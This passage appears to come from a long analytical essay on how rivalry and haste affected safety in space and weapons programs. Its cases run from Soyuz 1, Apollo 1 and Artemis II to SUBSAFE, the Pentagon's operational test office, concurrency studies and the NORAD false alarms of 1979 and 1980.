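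Investigators blamed Soyuz 1's parachute container. During the descent, its interior opened to the thin outside air while the cabin around it stayed at sea-level pressure. They thought the pressure difference squeezed the container inwards until it gripped the packed parachute. The Space Review explains that the three earlier tests could not have revealed this problem, because one capsule blew up before re-entry, another never left the pad, and the third had a hole in its base that equalized the pressure.

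Engineers had also dropped test capsules from aircraft at least four times without finding the fault. The official explanation was chance. Boris Chertok, one of Mishin's deputies, later gave another, which RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident* summarizes. He thought sticky material got into the parachute container when the factory baked the capsule's heat protection in an oven, because the container's proper cover was not ready. The drop-test capsules wore ordinary foam and never went through the oven. If Chertok was right, the capsules that engineers tested differed in a critical way from the one that flew. Konstantin Feoktistov, a leading Soyuz designer, doubted this theory because the production records did not support it and two sets of inspectors would have had to miss the contamination.

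On either explanation, Soyuz 2 probably had the same fault. The solar panel that stopped its launch may have saved three lives.

The engineers made the container wider, conical and smooth inside, and began photographing each stage of packing. They also flew six more Soyuz spacecraft without crews before a cosmonaut went up again in October 1968, the same month as Apollo 7.

### The list of 203 faults

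According to a much-repeated story, Yuri Gagarin and senior technicians found 203 structural faults in Soyuz 1 and listed them in a ten-page memo that superiors suppressed. IFLScience traces the list to *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, and calls the claims heavily disputed. The book relied on Venyamin Russayev, supposedly a former KGB officer. Historians quoted in *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* called the book's account grossly inaccurate. The count of 101 anomalies from April 14, which covered both spacecraft, is better documented.

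There is also no good evidence that Komarov flew against his will. Mishin's notes, described in Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, indicate that Komarov himself pressed for crewed flights as soon as possible. He is calm in the last transmissions on record. In another legend, he screamed at Soviet leaders over the radio as he fell, but the antenna he would have needed was in the lines of the main parachute, which never left its container.

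### Who could have refused

| | Apollo 1 | Soyuz 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier uncrewed flights | Two, both capsules recovered | Three, none fully successful |
| Known problems | Unfinished changes, leaking coolant, faulty equipment | Three failures, a new heat shield, 101 anomalies |
| Missing test | A fire in a full-scale mock-up | A complete flight and landing without a crew |
| Formal check | A list of open problems, left unsigned | A State Commission, which approved |

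NASA could have stopped the rehearsal by refusing to proceed without the signed list. But a signature would have helped only if someone on the list had thought about fire, and the label "not hazardous" made that less likely. The astronauts had raised concerns about the flammable material with managers in August 1966. Managers ordered it removed, but nobody made sure it stayed out.

On Soyuz, each chief designer vouched for his own system. Mishin insisted in 1990 that pressure from above had not caused mistakes, because no supervisor would have approved a flight without being certain of his own system. That may be true, but each could be certain of his own system even though no Soyuz had yet flown successfully. According to Siddiqi, a basic rule of the early space race was to complete one fully successful uncrewed flight before a crewed one.

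At least three senior men objected to the launch at various stages but were outvoted. None of them suspected the parachute. Prudnikov was worried about the heat shield, but an extra uncrewed flight to test it would very probably have exposed the parachute fault as well.

The race mattered more directly to Soyuz 1. Siddiqi concludes that the American lead ultimately motivated the decision to fly, and he finds clear pressure from party leader Leonid Brezhnev and Dmitriy Ustinov. The approach of May Day and a summit of communist leaders explains the late April date better than the race does, much as an anniversary explains the date of the R-16 launch.

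The link to the rivalry is weaker for Apollo 1. NASA was working to meet President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing by the end of the decade, which grew out of the rivalry, but none of the board's eleven findings mentions a deadline or the Soviet Union. *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, reports a critic's charge that the agency had put speed above safety, and replies that meeting schedules "was not the whole story". On March 9, 1967, less than seven weeks before Komarov's death, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry.

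### The Artemis heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision after Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in late 2022. Its Orion capsule landed safely, but charred material had broken away from the heat shield in more than 100 places. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, said openly that the United States was in a race with China to return to the Moon. The next flight, Artemis II, was due to carry four astronauts in November 2024.

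An early NASA account described the damage to Orion's heat shield mildly, saying that material "wore away differently than predicted". The agency's Office of Inspector General was blunter in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). It also reported unexpected melting in the bolts that joined Orion's two main parts, and 24 faults in its power distribution. Smithsonian magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places* quotes the auditors' warning that a repeat of the shield damage could mean losing the vehicle or its crew.

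Engineers traced the damage to gas trapped in the heat shield. The shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars, wears away and gives off gas as it absorbs heat. On Artemis I, Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. During the rise, the outer layer stopped wearing away while the inside stayed hot enough to produce gas. Where the Avcoat was not porous enough, pressure built up and cracked it. According to SpaceNews, the key clue was that the more porous areas had not cracked. Avcoat had been through more than 1,000 ground tests before the flight (Scientific American, *NASA’s Artemis Program Hits Another Delay*), but the tests had not reproduced this sequence of heating.

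NASA postponed Artemis II to September 2025 and then, in December 2024, to April 2026. It decided to keep the heat shield already fitted and shorten the rise between the two periods of heating. The new path removed about half of each launch window, according to The Space Review. Replacing the shield would have delayed the mission further, Scientific American reported. So NASA still waited 17 months despite the race, but the schedule counted against the more thorough repair.

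Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA research scientist, thought the agency still did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it. He called the plan "playing Russian roulette" (Fortune, 2026). In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* he describes a meeting at NASA headquarters on January 8, 2026, where he had expected a technical discussion. He writes that Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, opened by declaring the decision final, and that he could not present his case.

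NASA gave a better hearing to two other skeptics, members of an independent review team who initially opposed flying the shield as built. Team member Hill says in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* that NASA's testing and openness won them over, and that the team was unanimous on every conclusion. NASA also tested what would happen if large pieces of the shield came off entirely, and its engineers found that the structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive. The Soyuz managers had no comparable evidence when they launched Komarov within three months of recovering a capsule with a hole in its shield.

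Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026 and landed safely on April 10. In October NASA (2026) confirmed that its heat shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that NASA counted nine damaged spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

One safe landing is weak evidence about the risk the crew took, since a single success supports a lower bound on reliability of only 5 percent. The drop from 103 spots to nine is much better evidence. NASA had predicted that the shorter path would reduce the damage, and NASA (2026) found the result consistent with the agency's ground tests. This supports the agency's explanation of the cracking, but it does not justify the agency's refusal to let Camarda argue his case.

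The Artemis III crew inspected their Orion on November 17 (NASA, *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion*, 2026). NASA plans to fly them in 2027, before the first landings in 2028. Their heat shield has more uniform Avcoat, which should let gas escape more evenly. The new shield should be safer than the old one, but it will first fly with people aboard.

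## Tests and acceptance rules that survived the pressure

NASA's long delay of Artemis II shows that a safety check can hold up a flight even during a race with a rival. Here, a test or rule survived the pressure if people kept applying it close to a deadline and it delayed or stopped something at least once. The second condition excludes signatures that people collect only out of habit.

It also matters when a rule began. The Air Force developed random test launches and formal control of design changes while it was still rushing missiles into silos. The Navy's submarine safety rules and the Pentagon's test office came after failures, when few people were arguing for speed, so there was little evidence that they could withstand pressure until they faced a later deadline.

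### Missiles drawn at random

A missile that has sat in a silo for years may not perform like one carefully prepared for a test, because its propellant ages and a mechanic's mistake can go unnoticed. The Air Force therefore picks a few Minuteman missiles at random from its bases each year, replaces their warheads with instrumented dummies, and ships the missiles to Vandenberg, where it launches them towards Kwajalein in the Pacific. The Navy runs similar tests on missiles from its submarines.

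Random choice matters because a commander who could pick the missile would pick a good one. If a fraction f of the force has a fault, the chance that n launches include at least one faulty missile is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With four launches a year, a fault in half the missiles has a 94 percent chance of turning up in the first year. For a fault in one missile in ten, the chance is 34 percent in the first year and 88 percent within five years. For a fault in one missile in fifty, it is only 33 percent even within five years. The launches are therefore likely to reveal a common fault that would cripple the force, but they can easily miss mistakes that affect only a few missiles. They also measure reliability better than Golden Ram, in which the Air Force kept launching Atlas missiles until it got five successes in a row.

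These tests are still less realistic than they sound, because crews handle and check each missile beforehand and it flies from a test silo. In the 1960s the Air Force tried a few very short flights from working silos. The first, in South Dakota in 1965, succeeded, but the next three attempts, in North Dakota, failed.

A random launch tests a missile that is already on duty, so nobody can use it to hold the missile back. The practice uses up a few missiles a year and delays nothing, which probably explains why it has lasted about sixty years. It does catch failures. In 2018 and again in 2023, controllers had to destroy a Minuteman over the Pacific after something went wrong in flight. But when rivalry was sharpest, in 2022, the Pentagon postponed a Minuteman test and then canceled it. Russia had invaded Ukraine and raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, and the Pentagon wanted to avoid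 a misunderstanding. That was a sensible reason, but it means that random launches only partly meet the definition of survival, and they have never had to hold up a deployment.

### Control of design changes

Formal control of changes grew out of the Atlas failures, and it works roughly like this:

1. Engineers freeze an approved description of the design.
2. Anyone who wants to change it must submit a written proposal that covers the effect on cost, schedule and neighboring parts.
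3. A board that includes the managers of the affected parts hears the proposal, and its chair accepts or refuses it.
4. Inspectors check the finished hardware against the updated drawings.

A readiness review follows before launch, in which managers must close or explain every open problem.

General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Minuteman program, brought the method to NASA when he moved to Apollo in 1964. It had been on paper there for more than two years when North American delivered the unfinished Apollo 1 capsule, but it was not followed during the rush.

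NASA kept to its acceptance rules after the Apollo 1 fire, even as the end-of-decade deadline approached. Inspectors found 1,407 wiring discrepancies in the capsule for the first Saturn V, and the repairs helped to delay that flight. George Low, who took over the Apollo spacecraft, chaired a board that ruled on every change. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, he recalled that the board met 90 times in the two years before the first landing and approved 1,341 of the 1,697 changes it considered, which means it rejected about a fifth.

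Low was responsible for both the schedule and the design, so he was not an independent judge of proposed changes. He did not need to be, because a manager in a hurry has good reason to refuse them. Each change requires new drawings and tests and can introduce errors, so refusing one usually saves time.

Readiness reviews lack this advantage, since a review can only keep the launch date or delay it. The space shuttle Challenger passed its reviews in January 1986. The evening before launch, engineers at its booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers disputed the advice, the manufacturer's managers withdrew it, and seven astronauts died the next day.

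By 2002 NASA was looking outside the agency for ideas on safety. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that NASA and the Navy had begun an exchange that August about the Navy's SUBSAFE program, and that nearly all the information had gone from the Navy to NASA.

### Submarines after Thresher

The nuclear submarine Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive, with 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown. In the Navy's reconstruction, a pipe joint burst and flooded the engine room, and salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture froze in the air pipes and blocked them.

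The shipyard had already found signs of the fault. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the yard, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique. Fourteen percent were below standard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The inspection was a good one, but it was done on the condition that it did not delay the ship, so its results could not keep Thresher in port.

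The Navy immediately restricted the depth of all its submarines and created SUBSAFE in June, less than two months after the loss. The program's only purpose is to make sure that a submarine stays watertight and can get back to the surface if it floods. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE reverses the burden of proof used in the Thresher inspection. Sullivan explains that a submarine can be certified only if there are signed records of its design, materials, construction and testing. If a record is missing, there is no basis for a certificate, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The manager responsible for cost and schedule presents the records with two other officials present, one from the technical authority, which sets the engineering standards, and one from the safety office. Any of the three can stop the process until an issue is resolved.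 The Navy holds this review before sea trials and again before it lets the submarine operate without restrictions. Technical officials can approve exceptions, but they have to identify the risk and answer for the decision.

The delay is hard to measure in days because shipyards collect most of the records as they work. The clearest drawback was that submarines already in service had to stay in shallower water.

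Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified in 2003. It lost only Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not certified.

The old rate is an unfair baseline because it includes primitive boats and two world wars. From 1946 to 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate, it would have been expected to lose about seven in the next forty years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 percent, so the improvement is probably real. But SUBSAFE can't explain all of it, because a battery explosion sank one of the three and a collision sank another, and SUBSAFE wasn't designed to prevent either.

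Scorpion is an awkward case for SUBSAFE. It was built before Thresher sank, and The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013) notes that it had not received the design changes. Its last overhaul, in 1967, was shortened, and the Navy postponed much of the safety work because it needed the ship at sea. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause of the sinking that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. That may be right, although the cause is still disputed. Either way, the Navy had relaxed the rule within four years of creating it because it was short of submarines.

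SUBSAFE's own success later threatened the program. A review that began in 1984 led to a separate safety office, whose auditors found discrepancies in certified work. After the loss of Challenger made the review more urgent, senior engineers reported "an unacceptable level of complacency" and found that people had started to treat standards as goals. The Navy tightened the program again. In 2005 the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain and got home badly damaged, and officials told The Day that SUBSAFE had been critical to its return.

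### A report before full production

The Senate voted 91–5 in 1983 for an independent office of operational testing, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). One reason was mistrust of program staff. Congress knew they had an incentive to withhold bad news, because it could delay or end their program, according to the National Research Council.

Under the U.S. Code, a major program cannot start operational testing until the office's director has approved the test plan in writing, including its funding. The director also decides how many units the program must buy for the test. The contractor's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat. Afterwards the director reports whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. The department cannot approve full-rate production until the congressional defense committees have received the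 same report as the defense secretary.

The report does not have to be favorable, so a defense secretary could lawfully order a weapon in large numbers immediately after reading that it had failed. The director can refuse an inadequate test but cannot block a bad weapon, only embarrass its supporters.

Other clauses protect the director's independence. An older version of the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lets the director go directly to the defense secretary without anyone's approval. The president can remove the director but must tell Congress why.

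The office was weak at first. The National Research Council recounts that in 1987 auditors found the office had copied many of its supposedly independent reports word for word from the services' own documents. Officials agreed and blamed a shortage of staff. By 1998 the office had corrected many of these faults.

POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, published by a private watchdog group, lists what the office caught:

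- The Air Force approved full production of the C-17 transport aircraft without testing mass parachute drops. The office demanded a test, which showed that turbulence behind the aircraft could collapse the parachutes.
- An upgraded M1A2 tank moved its turret and gun without a command and fired its machine gun unintentionally. The Army had to change the design.
- Engineers had made more than 50 changes to the Javelin missile after its operational test in 1993. The office insisted on another test before the production decision of 1997, and the results led to a change that cured launch failures.

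POGO campaigns for the office, so this list covers the office's best moments. Fear of a rival did not set the deadline for any of the three weapons, so they show only that the law can withstand ordinary pressure to move quickly.

The B-1B bomber was a harder case because the Air Force was rushing to field it by 1986, during the Cold War. President Reagan announced the production decision in 1981, so the new office came too late to prevent it. Operational testing began three years after the announcement. POGO cites testimony that more than half the fleet had arrived before anyone started testing the defensive electronics, which turned out to jam the bomber's own offensive systems.

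Besides accepting delay, each program must by law pay for its own operational test. The National Research Council notes that a troubled program may have the least money left for testing because it spends more on repairs. The managers of the weapons that most need testing may therefore resent paying for it most.

Congress and the Pentagon have also left ways around the rule. The Missile Defense Agency could put interceptors on duty before an operational test, and POGO reports that in 2002 the test director had to negotiate for the agency's data piece by piece. A newer exception is the "middle tier", a fast route for prototyping and fielding that skips many of the usual steps. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Its staff told GAO auditors that the services could use this route to avoid tests (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026).

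### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. (Its breakdown by unit adds up to only 89 posts before the order. The other 37 may have belonged to units that the reorganization abolished.)

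Hegseth said in his memo that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he gave a better argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A test office assesses only the danger that soldiers will die using a bad weapon, but they can also die waiting for one.

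Some evidence supports him. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it reported no case of a fielded weapon with a defect that the smaller office had missed. But it may be too early to find one, because such defects tend to appear in heavy use or in war.

The savings are harder to attribute to leaner administration. If they came only from the 96 posts, each would have cost more than $3 million a year, so most of the money must have come from somewhere else, such as contracts. The order also ended all work for the office by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The institute ran the database of test results, and the office's remaining staff lost access to it for about two months.

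Staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, some in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. That drop overstates the effect of the cuts, because some of the programs removed had finished testing, merged or been canceled. The Army's new rifle was among the programs dropped, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. Failures of an earlier rifle, the M16, in Vietnam were among the scandals that led to the office's creation.

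Another possible motive relates directly to rivalry. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome helped prompt the decision. If they were right, the office lost staff partly because it was going to oversee testing of the most urgent program. Hegseth's memo gives only efficiency and speed as reasons, and anonymous sources cannot settle the matter. Military Times reports that the reorganization did abolish the directorate that covered missile defense, space and networked systems, although the office also set up a new unit for space.

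Congress has resisted the cuts, with limited results. Its defense act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. A spending law required the office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days, but Military Times found that the office had not done so by May. Amy Henninger became the office's director on March 23, 2026, after promising senators that she would press for speed and automation.

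Then, on July 30, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon said this would strengthen "operational security", but POGO found in mid-August that anyone who knew the addresses could still reach the files on the website. That month, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that the reports go back up and that Hegseth reverse the cuts. The bar on full-rate production is still law, but it depends on reports that a much smaller staff now writes.

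### Why some practices lasted

The table adds practices from the earlier cases. "Independent refusal" means that someone who was not responsible for the delivery date could say no. "Cheap" means that the practice barely changes that date.

| Practice | Independent refusal | Cheap in time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random launches of deployed missiles | No | Yes | Held, except in 2022 |
| Apollo change board after the fire | No | Yes | Held |
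| SUBSAFE certification | Yes | No | Held, except for Scorpion |
| Operational test before full production | Yes | No | Held, with fewer staff |
| Golden Ram's five straight launches | No | Yes | Held |
| Contractor operation of the Thule radar | No | Yes | Held, but ended early |
| Static firing of Saturn V stages | No | No | Held |
| Clearing the launch area for the N1 | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Military acceptance of two Soviet over-the-horizon radars | Yes | No | Held |
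| Clearing the launch area for the R-16 | No | Yes | Ignored |
| Signed problem list for Apollo 1 | No | Yes | Ignored |
| Static firing of the N1's whole first stage | No | No | Dropped |
| Successful uncrewed flight before Soyuz 1 | No | No | Dropped |
| Operational test before US interceptors went on duty | No | No | Dropped |

Legal force explains little about why these rules survived, because only the bar on full-rate production has it. That bar has held for four decades, but it applies only to what its wording covers. It did not prevent untested interceptors from being put on duty, and it requires a report without specifying how many people should be available to write it.

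The resources a practice needed are a somewhat better predictor of whether it survived. Five of the seven practices that needed few resources held, against four of the seven that needed many. But people in a hurry skip easy precautions too. The Apollo 1 list needed only a meeting and some signatures, and clearing the R-16's pad would have taken very little time.

Practices held most often when someone independent could refuse to proceed. All four practices with that safeguard held, compared with five of the other ten. The difference was largest among the expensive practices, where all three with the safeguard held and only one of the four without it did. The exception was the static firing of the Saturn V, for which NASA had plenty of money. Clearing people from the launch area was a precaution for both the R-16 and the N1. It was not followed at the R-16's pad, where the officers who should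 have sent people away were subordinates of the marshal who was sitting there. It was followed for the N1, whose range commanders did not work for its designers.

Fourteen hand-picked cases can't prove much, and some of the entries are debatable. Even if independence made no difference, all four of those practices would be among the nine survivors by chance about one time in eight.

Recent deaths may explain some of the same results. The N1's range commanders knew what had happened to the R-16's crew, Low's board followed the Apollo 1 fire, and SUBSAFE followed the loss of Thresher. People forget such deaths unless someone keeps reminding them. The Navy's submarine engineers must attend a yearly training session where they watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

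## Whether haste caused the failures

Because disasters leave more records than successes, hurried programs look worse than they were. Suppose that 20 of 100 hurried programs fail, and historians write about all 20 failures but only 10 of the 80 successes. A reader will find 20 failures in 30 cases, so haste will seem to ruin two-thirds of hurried programs when only a fifth failed.

To show that haste caused the failures, we would need to compare the true failure rate of hurried programs with that of similar unhurried programs, which are scarce. Governments tend to hurry weapons that are new, complex and secret, and such weapons may fail on any schedule. Sometimes the problems also come before the haste. GAO's *A Rare Opportunity for Lasting Change* (1992) reports that the Soviet threat was the usual reason given for concurrency, but that managers also used concurrency to absorb delays from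 existing technical and funding problems.

Two studies from RAND, a research institute that does much work for the Air Force, show why a study of failures also has to include successes. In *Extreme Cost Growth*, Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015) looked for common themes in six Air Force programs whose costs had soared. *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* then compared the six with four programs whose costs had grown little. The six tended to be much larger, more complex and more difficult. Some of what they had in common may therefore be typical of big, difficult programs.

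### Studies of concurrency

The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending for Congress, tried to measure the effect of concurrency in 1988. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, compared 14 American weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s. The measure was the share of the initial operational test that was planned to take place after officials approved production:

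concurrency = (end of test − production approval) / (end of test − start of test) × 100

Concurrency is 75 percent if officials approve production six months into a two-year test, and zero if they wait for the test to end.

| Concurrency | Programs | Average unit cost, as a share of the plan | Average delay, as a share of planned development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (66 percent or more) | 4 | 288% | About 50% |
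| Medium | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low (under 33 percent) | 5 | 193% | 59% |

Costs tended to rise more in the more concurrent programs, but the correlation was weak, at 0.38, so concurrency accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. With only 14 programs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero nearly one time in five. The Copperhead artillery shell and a version of the CH-47 helicopter were both 67 percent concurrent, but Copperhead cost more than five times the planned amount per unit, while the helicopter cost 41 percent more than planned.

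Glass reports a correlation of 0.12 between concurrency and delay. The figures in the study's own table give minus 0.12, so the more concurrent programs were, if anything, slightly less late. Both correlations are close to zero.

The sample probably makes concurrency look safer than it was, because it contains only weapons that reached the troops. It leaves out the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, a highly concurrent program that the defense secretary canceled after the Army had spent $2 billion. The delay measure compares each program only with its own plan, so a hurried weapon can miss an ambitious date and still arrive years before a slower program would have delivered it. The Pentagon did not prepare a slower plan for comparison, and Glass suggested that Congress might ask for one.

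Two other reviews found no clear harm either. In 1977 the Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, looked at 62 programs going back to 1940 and found no correlation between concurrency and meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. It recommended more concurrency. The board did not publish detailed data, so Glass could not check the result.

*An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth* (Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues, 1993) drew on a database of 197 programs, though each comparison could use only some of them. It measured concurrency as the months between the decision to start low-rate production and the end of operational testing. Adjusted for inflation and changes in quantity, costs grew by about 20 percent on average, with no strong pattern by concurrency. Among programs whose production and testing overlapped, those with more overlap seemed to have less cost growth.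 The researchers warned that some of their dates were wrong.

Such comparisons can mislead. Drezner and colleagues found that costs grew by 26 percent in programs that built prototypes and by 16 percent in those that did not. They suggest that managers build prototypes when the technology is difficult, so the difference is weak evidence that prototypes raise costs. Managers may likewise choose concurrency when they expect the design to be easy, which would hide some of the harm concurrency does.

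GAO has found much larger effects by examining what engineers knew at each stage. Its *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) reports that among programs that reviewed the preliminary design of the whole system before starting development, unit costs fell by 13 percent and schedules grew by 12 percent. Among programs that did not, unit costs rose by 34 percent and schedules grew by 46 percent. Programs that tested a complete prototype before the final design review also had much shorter delays.

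These results are less solid than they look. GAO called its first analysis, which covered 15 programs and eight practices in 2018, "exploratory". Checking eight practices against two outcomes takes 16 comparisons, and if each has a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, there will probably be at least one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2021) reported a link for the fourth year in a row. However, GAO had reached that year's 24 programs by adding to its earlier sample, so the four results are not independent.

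The estimated benefit of an early design review has also shrunk. The 2020 estimate was 47 percentage points less cost growth and 35 points less schedule growth. Defense One (2022) put the savings at 36 and 31 percent. Those savings are still large, but well-run programs may be better at both holding early reviews and controlling costs. If the reviews account for even part of the savings, what engineers know when they commit to a design matters more than how many months testing and production overlap.

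None of these studies counts deaths or false alarms, so they bear only indirectly on the worst cases.

### Fast programs that worked

Some programs went well despite heavy overlap between development and production. The Army's Pershing I missile was approved for production more than two years before field testing began, and according to Glass it met its most critical goals without significant delays or cost increases. Corona and Polaris are more useful comparisons, because fear of Soviet missiles drove both and each had serious failures along the way.

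President Eisenhower approved Corona, the first American spy satellite program, in February 1958, four months after Sputnik. The satellites took photographs on film and dropped it in a capsule, which an aircraft was supposed to catch over the Pacific. Launches began a year later under the cover name Discoverer. None of the first twelve launches led to the recovery of a capsule. Some satellites never reached orbit, film tore in the vacuum, and capsules came down in the wrong place or not at all.

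The engineers switched to a tougher film and changed the small thrusters that spun the capsule to keep it steady. They then flew a satellite with instruments in place of a camera. The Navy recovered its capsule from the ocean in August 1960. About a week later the next satellite returned the first photographs, and Corona continued to fly until 1972.

Corona's failures were tolerable, though in July 1960 the program would have looked like a clear case of haste. Nobody was aboard, no commander was relying on the satellites yet, and a new one went up about every six weeks, so the engineers had many chances to learn. The N1's designers also expected to find faults in flight, but each attempt used up a Moon rocket, and they got only four attempts.

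Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, had to be dependable from its first patrol. After Sputnik, the Navy brought its service date forward by several years, to 1960. The Navy accepted a shorter range for the first version, and shipbuilders lengthened an attack submarine already under construction to fit 16 missiles. The first test flights failed, and the first full success came in April 1959. In July 1960 the submarine *George Washington* fired two missiles while submerged, and it left on patrol that November.

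The Navy had relaxed the requirements but kept the tests. Before the first patrol, the crew had launched the missile from the submarine they would use in war, while Air Force crews were still struggling to launch Atlas.

The W47 warhead turned out much worse. Its designers came to doubt that it was safe in an accident, because a fire or a fall that set off its conventional explosive at one point might cause a nuclear explosion. The obvious remedy was to redesign the core and test the new version, but in late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing. The halt lasted until September 1961.

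The designers instead put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the warhead's core to prevent a nuclear explosion. A small motor would pull the wire out when the warhead was armed. In storage the wire could become brittle and then break or stick, leaving the warhead a dud. By the mid-1960s, estimates suggested that as many as three-quarters of one version would not work, and the warheads had to be rebuilt.

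Both the deadline and the test moratorium contributed. The designers could have tested a safer core in time for 1960 if there had been no moratorium, or waited for testing to resume if there had been no deadline. A nuclear test of a new warhead might have missed this fault, which developed with age. Storing some warheads for a few years and then testing the motor would have been more likely to reveal it, but no program due in 1960 could have done that before deployment.

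In May 1962 another submarine fired a Polaris with a live warhead, which exploded as planned over the Pacific. This single success was weak evidence that the warheads were reliable, because the test would have had a one-in-four chance of succeeding even if three-quarters of them had already been duds.

### False alarms without a rush

By 1979 NORAD had almost twenty years of experience with missile warning and had spent about a decade replacing its computers, a project that was running late. On November 9, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and the displays showed a massive Soviet attack. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding adds that a circuit in a ground station failed briefly at the same time. Ding says the United States began "retaliation measures", but the known steps were protective. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without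 him. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate facility.

The next alarms came from a failed computer chip that cost 47 cents. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs them from declassified documents. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command centers to check that the lines were working. Each message gave the number of incoming missiles, which should have been zero. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages appeared to report an attack. The system lacked an adequate error check. A standard one, in which the receiving computer compares the message with a number calculated from its contents, could have exposed the corruption.

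On June 3, at about 2:25 in the morning in Washington, this happened:

1. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.
2. About two minutes after the first warning, the command ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's sensors had detected no launch.
3. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft. Then 2,020 land-based missiles appeared.
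4. The Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already landed.
5. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior commanders, though everyone already thought the data were false. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off.
6. The alert ended at 2:58.

Engineers then put the computers back in the same arrangement to see whether the fault would return. It did, on June 6, and Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again. NORAD changed the message format afterwards. (The chip does not explain everything. Some displays showed six missiles or 9,000, which are hard to produce by inserting 2s.)

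There is no sign that a Soviet deadline hurried the message format or the chip into service, so a dangerous false alarm can happen without haste. Rivalry still mattered. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that the procedures assumed the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. That helps explain why officers kept following them after they had good reason to disbelieve the display.

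### Complexity, interests and distant users

Three scholars offer explanations that do not depend on haste. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are built into systems that are both complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each device can also interact with the rest of the system.

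The N1's first flight fits this well. Fire damaged some wiring, and a monitor meant to protect the rocket shut down every engine. The 1979 alarm fits too. But a missing lock wire in an interceptor, or a silo arm that fails to move, is a simple fault in a single part, and the Welch panel found that many missile defense failures were of this kind. Failure does not require complexity. The Army's cargo trailers, for example, are hard to blame on secret technology or mysterious interactions. GAO reports that the Army bought 6,700 of them before tests showed that they damaged the trucks pulling them, and most ended up in storage.

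Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's theory against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many more close calls than the good safety record suggested, and put more weight than Perrow on the interests of organizations. Military units have missions, budgets and reputations to protect, so they may hide mistakes or blame an operator, and so learn less from near misses than they should.

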